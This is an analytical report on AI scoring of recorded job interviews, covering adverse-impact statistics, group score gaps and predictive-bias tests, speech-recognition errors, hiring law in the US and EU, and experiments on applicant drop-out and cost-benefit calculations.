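American regulators have used the four-fifths rule to compare selection rates since 1978. A selection rate below .80 of another group's rate is a sign of adverse impact, meaning that the procedure screens out one group much more than another. Suppose 200 men and 100 women record an interview, and the employer advances 60 men and 20 women. The selection rates are 30% and 20%, a ratio of .67. If the employer advanced 24 women instead of 20, the ratio would be exactly .80.

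The four-fifths rule works badly with small numbers. Booth, Hickman and colleagues (2021), in *Bias and Fairness in Multimodal Machine Learning*, give the example of an employer that selects 3 of 50 men and 7 of 50 women, so that the men's selection rate is .43 of the women's. Choosing ten of the 100 applicants at random would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time.

A small difference in average scores between two groups can also produce a large difference in their selection rates if the employer advances only a few people. The table gives the ratio of the selection rates, assuming scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread.

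| Score gap (d) | Half of the higher-scoring group advances | A quarter advances | A tenth advances |
|---|---|---|---|
| .05 | .96 | .94 | .91 |
| .14 | .89 | .83 | .78 |
| .20 | .84 | .76 | .69 |

A group difference of d = .20, which psychologists usually call small, passes the four-fifths rule if the employer uses the score to reject the bottom half of applicants but fails it if the employer uses the score to pick the top tenth.

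### Gaps in HireVue's scores

Liff and colleagues report AI-score gaps from -.14 to .06 in their training sample, where a negative figure means a group scored below white, male or younger applicants. The lowest figure was for Hispanic applicants on coordinating people and resources, and the highest was for Asian applicants on dependability. The training penalised differences between groups to keep these gaps small.

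Liff and colleagues also report an average gap of -.01, but this is not very informative because positive and negative gaps cancel out. The software scored Black applicants slightly lower than white applicants on 14 of the 15 competencies, whereas the human raters scored them slightly higher on about half. Liff and colleagues write that the software's gaps were similar to or smaller than the raters' for every competency, but for composure the raters scored Black applicants .05 higher and the software scored them .13 lower. Some of the change may come from a difference in who was scored. The software's adaptability figures cover more than 50,000 people, but the raters scored only 2,829 answers on that competency.

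The real gaps between racial groups may be larger than the reported ones, because software guessed each applicant's race from a still image and was right 87% of the time. Suppose two groups are the same size and 13% of each are labeled as the other. The measured gap would then be 74% of the real one (.87 − .13 = .74), so a measured gap of .14 would mean a real gap of .19.

Liff and colleagues had self-reported demographic data from applicants at four of the five employers with performance data. The gaps there were wider, from -.20 to .10. Women scored below men at three of the four employers, by .09 to .14. The largest gap was between Black and white applicants for maintenance jobs, who answered a question about safety and compliance. Liff and colleagues write that the confidence interval included zero in twelve of the fourteen comparisons, but their table shows this for only nine.

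### Gaps in the field experiment

Avery and colleagues found gaps in the opposite direction. The software scored women .25 standard deviations above men, while the recruiters scored them .11 below, a gap that was not statistically significant (p = .08). The software also scored underrepresented minorities, mostly Black and Hispanic applicants, .19 above white and Asian applicants, while the recruiters scored them .14 below.

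Penalizing a model for score differences between groups during training therefore does not guarantee equal average scores among a particular employer's applicants. The women who recorded an interview may also have been a more select group, because a smaller share of women than men recorded one. When the researchers controlled for applicants' backgrounds, the gender gap in the software's scores fell from .19 to about .10 points on the five-point scale.

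Comparing 42% with 63% exaggerates the contrast between the shortlists. So many applicants tied for the recruiters' highest scores that the recruiters' top tenth and top quarter are the same list, which holds about a quarter of the applicants. The table also compares both judges at the top quarter. The ratios are calculated from the share of men in each list and in the whole group.

| Shortlist | Share of men | Ratio of selection rates | Group with the lower rate |
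|---|---|---|---|
| Software's top tenth | 42% | .51 | Men |
| Software's top quarter | 48% | .65 | Men |
| Recruiters' top quarter | 63% | .84 | Women |

The recruiters' list passes the four-fifths rule, but the software's lists fail it to the disadvantage of men, whom American employment law protects as well as women. Avery and colleagues correctly describe the software's shortlists as more diverse, and many technology employers would welcome that. But the software could have produced more diverse lists by identifying ability that the recruiters missed or by overrating some applicants. A test of predictive bias is needed to tell which.

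### Why equal averages do not establish equal accuracy

Suppose two groups have identical score distributions, so their average scores and selection rates are equal. The scores correlate .40 with job performance in the first group and 0 in the second. If the employer hires the top tenth of each, hires from the first group perform on average .70 standard deviations above their group's mean (.40 × 1.75), while hires from the second perform no better than people chosen at random from their group. Stronger applicants in the second group lose jobs to weaker ones, but comparing the groups' average scores and selection rates would not reveal this.

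This could happen if software transcribed one group's speech badly, or if raters understood one group's stories less well. None of the thirty people who rated HireVue's training answers was Black, although image software classified about 17% of the applicants as Black. Penalizing a model for score gaps between groups brings the groups' averages closer together, but it cannot correct the order of applicants within a group.

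Psychologists test for predictive bias with a regression:

performance = b₀ + b₁ × score + b₂ × group + b₃ × score × group

Here group is 1 for members of one group and 0 for everyone else. If b₃ is not zero, the same increase in score predicts a different change in performance in each group. If b₃ is zero but b₂ is not, one group performs better on average than the other at the same score, so the score consistently underrates that group.

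Avery and colleagues ran this test using whether applicants got a new job, instead of job performance, as the outcome. For gender, b₃ was almost exactly zero. For ethnicity, each extra point on the software's score was associated with an 11.5 percentage point higher chance of a new job among white and Asian applicants and a 6.1 point higher chance among underrepresented minorities. The difference is not statistically significant, and they conclude that predictiveness did not vary by gender or ethnicity. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about -15 to 4 points, so the score could have no predictive value for minority applicants.

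Their figures also imply that men with an average software score found a new job about 6 percentage points more often than women with the same score, but the margin of error is roughly 7 points either way. Even a reliable difference would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that the software overrates women or that other employers discriminate against them.

Liff and colleagues had real performance data but did not report a test of predictive bias. Their sample of 1,124 people would have been too small for a good one. If the true correlation between interview scores and performance were .24 in one group and .12 in another, researchers would need about 1,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

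### Gaps from face and voice

Booth and colleagues examined how the choice of data affects these gaps. They collected mock interviews from 733 people, mostly students, and had research assistants rate how hireable each person was. They then selected 262 men and 262 women with the same average rating, so any gap in the models' scores came from the modelling. They trained models on words, voice, face and body movement, or all of these, and compared men's and women's selection rates for the top tenth.

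| Data used | Correlation with human ratings | Correlation for women minus men | Ratio of selection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | .45 | .04 | .87 |
| Voice | .35 | .07 | .87 |
| Face and body | .16 | .15 | .52 |
| All combined | .46 | .09 | .76 |

The ratio divides the lower selection rate by the higher one, so chance alone pushes it below 1. Picking 52 of these 524 people at random would give an average ratio of about .82. The results for words and voice are no worse than that, but the result for face and body is far worse. Adding voice and face to the words raised accuracy by only .01 and moved the ratio from above the four-fifths threshold to below it.

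The researchers also tried removing the measurements that best revealed a person's gender until a model could no longer predict it. They had to drop about a third of the word measurements, 94% of those from the voice and all of those from the face and body. The combined model's accuracy fell from .46 to .38, but the ratio rose to .87 and the difference in accuracy between men and women disappeared. Scaling the measurements separately for men and women helped less, and it resembles the practice of adjusting test scores by group, which Congress banned in 1991.

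### Speech-recognition errors

A model that uses only words still depends on software to transcribe them. According to Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025), major systems make far more errors for Black speakers than for white speakers. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) tested four commercial systems on English from the Pacific Northwest and linked the errors for African American speakers to how they pronounce particular vowels. One example is pronouncing "cot" and "caught" differently, whereas many white speakers in the region pronounce them the same.

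Worse transcripts do not always lead to unfair scores. Hickman, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Speech Recognition Bias in Personnel Selection*, transcribed two sets of mock interviews, with 1,014 and 414 people, using one human method and four automatic ones, then trained scoring models on each set of transcripts. The commercial services were less accurate for some groups in nearly every comparison by gender, race and whether English was the speaker's second language. However, these errors did not meaningfully change the gaps in average scores between groups or how closely the scores matched human ratings in each group.

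One likely reason is that these models add up thousands of small weights, so a few lost words make little difference. This is the most direct evidence on the question, and it is reassuring about ordinary differences in accent, but it does not cover speakers whose speech the software can barely transcribe.

The ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) cites a research article which found that several speech recognition systems did ten times worse on the speech of deaf and hard-of-hearing people, getting half the words wrong on average. At that error rate, a key word that an applicant says once has about an even chance of being transcribed correctly, so a strong answer could look much like a weak one.

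### Validity evidence under American federal law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act covers race, sex and other characteristics. If a hiring procedure disproportionately screens out a group defined by one of them, the employer must show that the procedure is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer shows this, an applicant can win by identifying an equally useful procedure with less impact that the employer refused to adopt. These rules on disparate impact apply whether or not the employer intended to discriminate.

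The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies issued in 1978, set out what counts as evidence that a selection procedure is valid. Employers need this evidence when a procedure has adverse impact, so an employer whose selection rates are similar across groups may never have to validate its scores. The strongest defence for an AI score is a study of its criterion-related validity. The Guidelines also accept evidence that a test samples the work itself, but not as the main support for a test of a trait such as personality or judgement, so an employer could hardly defend a dependability score that way. Evidence that a test measures a trait which other research has linked to the job is acceptable too, though this takes more work to establish.

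Close agreement with human raters does not meet the Uniform Guidelines' standard on its own. An employer can rely on another organisation's criterion-related study if the jobs involve substantially the same work. A call centre could plausibly use HireVue's studies, but a hospital hiring nurses could not. The Guidelines also call for a study of predictive bias where technically feasible, but few employers have enough people in one job to do one. Similarly, SIOP's professional standards treat a gap in average scores as a reason to test for predictive bias.

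In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases the lowest priority, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) later moved to close charges that rested only on that theory. The order did not change Title VII, so applicants can still sue.

### State, city and European rules

Illinois, New York City, Colorado and the European Union have added rules on AI in hiring. At the end of 2025, the Colorado and EU timetables were under revision, so employers need to check the current dates.

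Illinois has regulated AI analysis of video interviews since 2020. Employers must tell applicants about the analysis, explain how it works, get their consent, and delete a recording within 30 days of an applicant's request. An employer that relies only on AI to decide who gets an in-person interview must also report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state. An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, effective 1 January 2026, bars employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect.

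New York City has enforced its audit law since July 2023. Employers that use automated tools to substantially assist or replace human decisions must get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the overall median. The law sets no minimum ratio between these shares and requires no evidence that the scores predict performance. Comparing groups at the median can also hide the effect of a strict shortlist, because the same score gap produces a lower ratio when fewer applicants pass.

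Colorado's 2024 AI law requires employers and developers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI in important decisions, including hiring. Employers must assess a system's impact and tell applicants about it. In August 2025 the legislature postponed the start from February to June 2026 so that it could reconsider the law.

The EU's AI Act has banned software that infers emotions in the workplace since 2 February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidance applies the ban to job applicants. The ban covers inferences from biometric data such as the face or voice, so it would apply to a model that scores positive emotion from facial movements, but not to one that uses only a transcript.

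The Act classes AI that evaluates job candidates as high-risk, and this includes transcript scoring. Developers must check their training data for bias, document how accurate the system is and design it so that people can oversee it. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 at the latest.

### The complaint against Intuit and HireVue

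On 19 March 2025, civil rights groups including the ACLU filed a complaint with the EEOC and the Colorado Civil Rights Division on behalf of D.K., a Deaf Pawnee woman. She had worked for the software company Intuit over several tax seasons and earned a bonus each year. In 2024 she applied for promotion to seasonal manager, and Intuit asked her to record a HireVue interview. According to the complaint, some of the spoken content had no subtitles and Intuit did not provide the human captioning she requested. Intuit rejected her, and her feedback included advice to "practice active listening".

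According to the complaint, software that measured how closely Intuit staff followed a script had earlier given D.K. low marks because it misrecognized her speech, and Intuit responded by moving her from phone calls to text chat. The ACLU argues that Intuit therefore knew speech recognition might fail her.

Her disability claims do not depend on the four-fifths rule or any other group statistic. The Americans with Disabilities Act requires reasonable accommodation for each applicant, and tests must measure a person's skills rather than the effects of an impairment. A vendor's evidence that average gaps between groups are small would be a poor answer to such a claim.

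Both companies rejected the allegations in statements to the press, and HireVue said Intuit had not used its AI scoring in this interview. The complaint does not contradict this, since it alleges only that HireVue's platform "can" score answers automatically. If HireVue is right, the case is mainly about captions and accommodation. Neither agency appears to have published a decision, and the EEOC must keep charges confidential unless they lead to a lawsuit.

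## Speed, cost and applicants who drop out

An employer might accept a score that predicts job performance a little less well than a live interview if it saves recruiters enough time. Most figures on savings come from companies that sell the software or from calculations, and few studies have measured the time or cost of hiring against a control group. The evidence is much better on how many applicants an employer loses by asking for a recording.

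### Savings that vendors and researchers calculate

4Spot Consulting's *Voice AI Recruitment*, a marketing page, credits voice software with a 60% cut in hiring time within six months. Scheduling time per vacancy fell from 4.2 hours to under 45 minutes, and the number of candidates each recruiter screened per day rose from 8–10 to more than 25. These figures compare the months before and after the software was introduced, so they include the effects of anything else that changed. Employers tend to buy such software when their backlog is worst, and hiring would often have become faster anyway. Consultants also have little reason to publicise projects that failed.

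*Phenom Delivers Most Advanced Conversational Voice Screening Agent for Hiring*, a press release on HRTech Cube from the hiring-software company Phenom, at least compares two groups of candidates. In it, an executive at the home-care company Elara Caring credits Phenom's phone interviewer with cutting hiring time by about 1.3 days, and says the people it interviewed worked three hours more per week than those whom recruiters interviewed. The difference in hours is evidence for the software only if candidates were randomly assigned to interviewers, because applicants who agree to talk to software minutes after applying may be keener to work. Both examples also involve live conversations rather than AVIs.

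Liff and colleagues give an example closer to AVIs, in which an employer with 25,000 applicants a year saves 12,500 hours. This figure is calculated, not measured, and assumes that the employer would otherwise have spent half an hour on every applicant, which few would do. An employer that used to interview only a tenth of them would save 1,250 hours. Half an hour is also long for a recorded interview, because the five or six answers in HireVue's data last about ten minutes in total. Watching all 25,000 recordings once would take about 4,200 hours.

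Estimates for other hiring software also depend heavily on what they count. *AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process* (2025) estimates that finding one suitable candidate takes 1.70 hours and costs $2.29 with an AI system, compared with 3.33 hours and $50 with a professional recruiter. The $50 is 3.33 hours of the recruiter's time at $15 an hour. At the same wage, the system's 1.70 hours would cost $25.50, so the $2.29 seems to cover only the computing and leave out the people who still interview the candidates.

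### Time to hire in a randomised experiment

Jabarian and Henkel measured hiring time against a control group in their experiment with an AI voice agent at a recruitment firm in the Philippines. The table gives the average number of days at each stage for people who applied online and went on to start a job.

| Stage | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Application to interview | 0.6 | 1.9 |
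| Interview to decision | 11.5 | 6.1 |
| Decision to first day at work | 12.7 | 11.6 |
| Total | 24.7 | 19.7 |

Applicants had their interviews sooner with the AI interviewer, but hiring took five days longer on average. The median was 22 days with the AI interviewer and 19 with a human. Both differences fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .06 and p = .05), so the safest conclusion is that the software did not make hiring faster.

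The delay came after the interview. A recruiter who has just spoken to an applicant can decide soon afterwards, but the recording and transcript of a software interview wait in a queue until somebody reviews them. In this experiment, the software group was also three times as large as the recruiter group, and the same recruiters had to make the decisions for both.

An employer whose recruiters watch AVIs would face the same queue. AI scoring could shorten it, because software can score a recording immediately, but the experiment did not test this. It would save less time if a recruiter checked every score before anyone advanced, as Greenhouse recommends.

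### Cost per interview

Jabarian and Henkel also estimated how many interviews the firm would need before the software paid for itself. If F is the one-off cost of setting it up, and each interview costs c_H with a recruiter and c_AI with the software, the break-even number is

n = F / (c_H − c_AI)

They set F at $10,000. For their lowest software price, they took a vendor's public rate of $0.08 a minute, or $0.77 for the median interview of 9.6 minutes, and raised it to $1.30 to allow for other expenses. The recruiters' costs are adjusted estimates, not figures from the firm's accounts.

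| Cost of a recruiter's interview | Software at $1.30 | Software at $2.06 | Software at $3.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.48 (low-wage country) | 8,475 interviews | 23,810 | Never |
| $3.50 (middle-wage country) | 4,545 | 6,944 | 21,277 |
| $6.37 (high-wage country) | 1,972 | 2,320 | 2,994 |

The first row applies to the Philippines, where the experiment took place. The formula has no term for any extra minutes that recruiters spend reviewing interviews they did not conduct. If $2.48 pays for ten minutes of a recruiter's work, five extra minutes of review would cost more than the $1.18 saved per interview, even at the lowest software price. Whether AVIs save the employer money also depends mostly on how much reviewing people still do.

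Jabarian advises employers to stop relying only on vendors' case studies and to run randomised tests, according to Poets&Quants for Execs' *AI Did The Job Interview. The Results Shocked Everyone*.

### Applicants who never record an interview

Recorded interviews save employers time partly because applicants do more of the work alone, and many applicants decline to do them. Avery and colleagues measured how many in a field experiment. Applicants in the control group only had to click a link, but some still dropped out because they had found another job or had not read the email. The control group's dropout rate therefore shows how many applicants an employer loses without any interview.

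| Next step | People invited | Share who completed it |
|---|---|---|
| Click a link to confirm interest | 667 | 85% |
| Live Zoom interview | 94 | 68% |
| Audio recording, human evaluator | 653 | 44% |
| Audio recording, AI evaluator | 643 | 42% |
| Video recording, human evaluator | 598 | 39% |
| Video recording, AI evaluator | 641 | 36% |

Across the four kinds of recorded interview, 40% of applicants finished, compared with 85% in the control group. Recording therefore drove away 53% of the people who would otherwise have continued (45/85). A live interview drove away 20%, although applicants had to book a time and answer the same five questions in front of a stranger. Only 94 people received an invitation to a live interview, so the true completion rate could be anywhere from about 59% to 77%, which is still far above 40%.

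Completion was 3 points lower when applicants were told that AI would evaluate them, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .17), with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 7 points to a gain of 1. Asking for video instead of audio lowered completion by 6 points (p = .003). Most of the loss therefore came from asking people to record themselves at all, and an employer that replaced AI scoring with human raters would regain few of these applicants. Switching to audio would help a little more, without reducing accuracy if the model scores only the transcript. Reminder emails, sent to a random half of applicants after five to seven days, made no detectable difference.

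#### Well-qualified applicants

Using several measures of qualification, Avery and colleagues found that strong applicants dropped out as well as weak ones, so employers can lose good candidates.

| Group | Click a link | Live interview | Recorded interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 85% | 68% | 40% |
| College degree or above | 87% | 67% | 41% |
| At least 8 years' experience (top quarter) | 88% | 77% | 39% |
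| At least 14 years' experience (top tenth) | 89% | 78% | 36% |
| Top quarter of résumé scores | 89% | 70% | 40% |
| Top tenth of résumé scores | 92% | 71% | 44% |
| Manager or above, from LinkedIn | 77% | 85% | 38% |

The live-interview percentages for the smaller groups are based on only a few people. For example, the 78% for the most experienced group could be 7 out of 9.

The figures for recorded interviews are more solid, and they are close to 40% in every row. The table suggests that qualified applicants left at about the same rate as everyone else, although Aka, Palikot and colleagues, whose own experiments are discussed below, describe the loss in this study as concentrated among the most qualified. Of the 100 applicants with the best résumé scores in a pool of 1,000, about 92 would remain in the control group and 44 after a recorded interview, but they would make up about 11% of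 the remaining applicants in both cases.

An employer with thousands of applicants can often accept this dropout rate because enough good people remain. In Dunlop and colleagues' Australian data, the median AVI had ten applicants, and an employer with that many would be choosing from about four.

#### Women and men

Women completed recorded interviews 5 percentage points less often than men (p = .01), while men and women in the control group were about equally likely to continue. The recorded interview reduced the share who continued by 7 percentage points more among women than among men (p = .055). Men's share of the people who finished was 5 percentage points higher than in the control group (p = .054). The gender gap was similar for audio and video and for AI and human evaluators. There was no such pattern by race in the data.

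This partly offsets the software's higher scores for women in the same experiment. An employer that looks only at the scores of people who finished will miss the women who never started.

### Why applicants drop out

The researchers ran a separate online experiment to find out why applicants drop out. They recruited 606 Americans who worked in the same fields or had the same skills as the real applicants, showed them the job advertisement, and kept only those who said they would apply. A random half imagined being invited to a recorded video interview, and the other half imagined being invited to a live one. Participants then rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to complete the interview and answered questions about the job and the employer. They earned a bonus for accurate guesses about things like the number of applicants and the wage.

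The average likelihood was 8.01 for the recorded interview and 8.77 for the live one. Real applicants were much less willing than the first figure suggests, but the difference goes in the same direction as in the field. The type of interview made no significant difference to the wage that participants expected, their view of working conditions or the effort they thought the interview would take. It did change two other beliefs:

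- participants thought the employer had invited 35% of applicants to the recorded interview but only 21% to the live one, so they expected more competition;
- they rated the recorded interview less fair, at 6.6 out of 10 compared with 7.8.

In a regression that includes all these beliefs, the likelihood of completing the interview is 0.38 higher for each extra point of perceived fairness and 0.011 lower for each extra percentage point of applicants invited. Multiplying these coefficients by the differences above gives the share of the 0.76 gap between the two interviews that each belief accounts for, which is about 0.46 for fairness and 0.15 for competition. The remaining gap is no longer statistically significant. Discomfort with technology was not a significant predictor either.

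The estimate for fairness is less certain. People who dislike an interview for any reason may call it unfair and also say they would skip it, and the regression cannot separate the effect of unfairness from that of general dislike. An experiment tested the effect of competition. Participants who were told that the employer had invited 75% of applicants gave an average likelihood of 6.5, compared with 8.5 for those told 3%. If the effect is proportional, the 14-point difference in beliefs about the two interviews would lower the likelihood by about 0.4, or half the gap. Competition may therefore matter more than the regression implies.

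Avery and colleagues suggest that employers screen more strictly before the interview stage and tell applicants they have done so. They did not test this advice on real applicants. Stricter screening would also leave fewer recordings to score, which would weaken the case for buying scoring software.

According to the review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), applicants judge a hiring procedure's fairness partly by whether it relates to the job, gives them a chance to show what they can do, treats everyone consistently, comes with an explanation and shows respect. An AVI does well on consistency, but nobody responds to what the applicant says. The review also describes two studies in which applicants thought better of an organisation when a human manager reviewed an AI's rejection. It warns that favourable reactions are not evidence that a procedure predicts performance.

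### Experiments with live AI interviewers

Applicants seem much more willing to talk to software that responds to them. When Jabarian and Henkel let applicants choose, 78% picked the AI voice agent over a human recruiter. The software phoned those who had not chosen in time, explained how it worked and asked them to decide, which may have raised the figure. Applicants who chose the AI agent had slightly lower test scores, by 0.23 on a six-level language scale and 2.2 points out of 100 on an analytical test.

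Among applicants randomly assigned to an interviewer, those who spoke to the AI software rated the interview about as highly as those who spoke to a recruiter, although they found it less natural. Fewer of them reported gender discrimination (3.3% compared with 6.0%). These responses come from a survey that only 14% of invited applicants completed. Technical problems affected 7% of applicants, and 5% ended the call because they did not want to talk to an AI.

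We can learn little about AVIs from these results. The software held a real conversation, and applicants knew that a human recruiter would make the decision. The jobs were entry-level customer service posts, for which several recruitment firms compete and a quick phone call is appealing. Jabarian thinks the technology currently best suits high-volume, structured roles, according to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*.

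*Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to showing what AI scores add, because recruiters in its two experiments saw the software's ratings. The interviews ran on the hiring platform micro1, where two of the four researchers work. The software talked with each applicant for 30 to 40 minutes, gave programmers a short coding task and rated each skill from "not familiar" to "senior".

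The first experiment covered four technical jobs and 1,108 people who had completed the interview. Some recruiters saw the software's report and each candidate's résumé, while others saw only the résumé and a résumé score. Hiring managers then interviewed the finalists without knowing which recruiter had chosen them. They passed 46% of those chosen with the report and 29% of those chosen without it, a difference of 17.5 percentage points with a standard error of 8.5.

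In the second experiment, 34,493 people applied for a junior programming job. The researchers randomly assigned 25,536 of them to a process that began with the AI interview, and recruiters chose 35 finalists from each group. In the AI group, 19 finalists passed, compared with 12 in the other group. The confidence interval for this 20-point difference runs from about −3 to 43, so it could be due to chance. Recruiters in the AI group also had more people to choose from. In the researchers' simulations, this gave the group an advantage of up to 4.5 points.

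Both experiments compare an interview with résumés alone, and almost any job-related interview should beat a résumé. The results therefore do not show that software judges answers better than a recruiter would, or that an AVI without follow-up questions would do as well. The experiments also measured outcomes in another interview, not performance at work.

In the experiments, 25% of invited applicants completed the AI interview. That is fewer than the 40% who recorded the shorter AVIs, but the jobs and applicants also differed. Age, education, experience, sex and résumé score together explained less than 1% of the variation in who dropped out. After the researchers controlled for these characteristics, software predictions of who would have passed the interview did not help explain drop-out either.

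Motivation seems to matter more. Five months later, 22.4% of people who had completed the interview listed a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 16.0% of those who had not. Even among those who completed the interview and failed it, the figure was 21.1%. People who completed the interview may have been looking harder for work.

Aka and colleagues estimate that the AI interview cut recruiters' work from about 160 hours to 82, but they modelled this instead of timing recruiters. They assumed that recruiters read 200 applications at a time and stop once they have filled the 35 interview slots. At $55 an hour, the saving is about $4,300. Applicants spent about 4,170 hours on the interviews, or 53 hours for every hour recruiters saved.

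### What the smaller pool costs the employer

An employer has to weigh the score's accuracy against the number of people it can assess. The Brogden–Cronbach–Gleser formula, named after the psychologists who developed it, puts both into one calculation. The gain in money over hiring at random is

ΔU = N × T × r × SD × z − C

N is the number of people hired, and T is the average number of years they stay. The correlation between the score and job performance is r, and z is the average score of the people hired, in standard deviations above the average of everyone assessed. SD is the yearly value to the employer of a one-standard-deviation increase in job performance. C is the total cost of the assessments.

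The product r × z is the average performance of the people hired, in standard deviations above average. If scores are normally distributed and the employer hires the top share p of those assessed, then

z = φ(c) / p

where c is the cut-off score that a share p of people exceed and φ(c) is the height of the normal curve at that point. Hiring a smaller share raises z, which is why a larger pool helps.

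Suppose an employer invites 1,000 applicants and hires 20. With AI-scored AVIs, 400 people complete the interview and r is .24, the average in HireVue's five samples. With live interviews, 680 attend and r is .32, the average for structured interviews with human scoring. Or the employer may have only enough recruiters for 100 live interviews and pick those applicants at random.

| Method | People assessed | Share hired | z | r | Average performance of hires (r × z) |
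|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-scored AVIs | 400 | 5% | 2.06 | .24 | .50 |
| Live interviews with everyone who attends | 680 | 2.9% | 2.28 | .32 | .73 |
| Live interviews, only 100 possible | 100 | 20% | 1.40 | .32 | .45 |

Live interviews produce clearly better hires if the employer can hold all of them, which takes 340 hours at half an hour each. If recruiters have time for only 100 live interviews, AVIs produce slightly better hires, because choosing from a pool four times as large more than makes up for their weaker scores. The two methods produce equally good hires at about 130 live interviews, or 65 hours of recruiters' time.

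Drop-out lowers the average performance of hires less than one might expect from the completion figures. If all 1,000 applicants had recorded an interview, the average performance of the AVI hires would have been .58 instead of .50. If only 250 had done so, as in Aka and colleagues' experiment, it would have been .45, the same as with 100 live interviews.

These figures assume that everyone who gets an offer accepts it, that scores and performance are normally distributed, and that drop-out is unrelated to how well a person would do the job. The evidence on qualifications makes the last assumption plausible but does not prove it. The AVIs' lead over 100 live interviews would disappear if the people who recorded an interview were, on average, just .05 standard deviations worse at the job than those who attended a live one.

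The two correlations also come from different studies and mostly different jobs. If HireVue's correlation were .18, the lower end of its confidence interval, the AVI hires would average only .37. Few employers would pick 100 people for live interviews at random, and if their résumé screening has any value, the people hired through live interviews would average more than .45.

Many employers use an AVI to decide whom to interview live, and in this example that works better than either limited option. Suppose the employer interviews the 100 applicants with the highest AI scores live, and the AI and live interview scores correlate .50. Choosing those 100 raises average performance by about .30. The live interviews then add about .36 instead of .45, because the AI score has already measured some of the same things. The total gain is about .66 for the same 50 hours of recruiters' time, if all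 100 attend.

Whether 680 live interviews are worth their cost depends on how much good performance matters in the job. People hired through live interviews perform .23 standard deviations better than those hired through AVIs. Across 20 hires, that is worth 4.7 × SD for each year they stay, where SD is the dollar value of a one-standard-deviation difference in yearly performance. The interviews take 340 hours, which costs $18,700 at $55 an hour. If the hires stay for one year, live interviews recover that cost when SD is above about $4,000, before counting the cost of the AVI software.

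That threshold is lower where recruiters' wages are low. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that an interview by a recruiter in the Philippines costs $2.48. At that rate, 680 interviews cost about $1,700, and SD needs to be only about $360, roughly a tenth of a year's pay in the lowest-paid of those jobs. This assumes that a 10-to-20-minute phone call predicts performance as well as the average structured interview, which is uncertain. If it does, saving on wages is a weak reason for that firm to replace recruiters with AVIs, and a shortage of recruiters during a hiring rush would be a stronger one.
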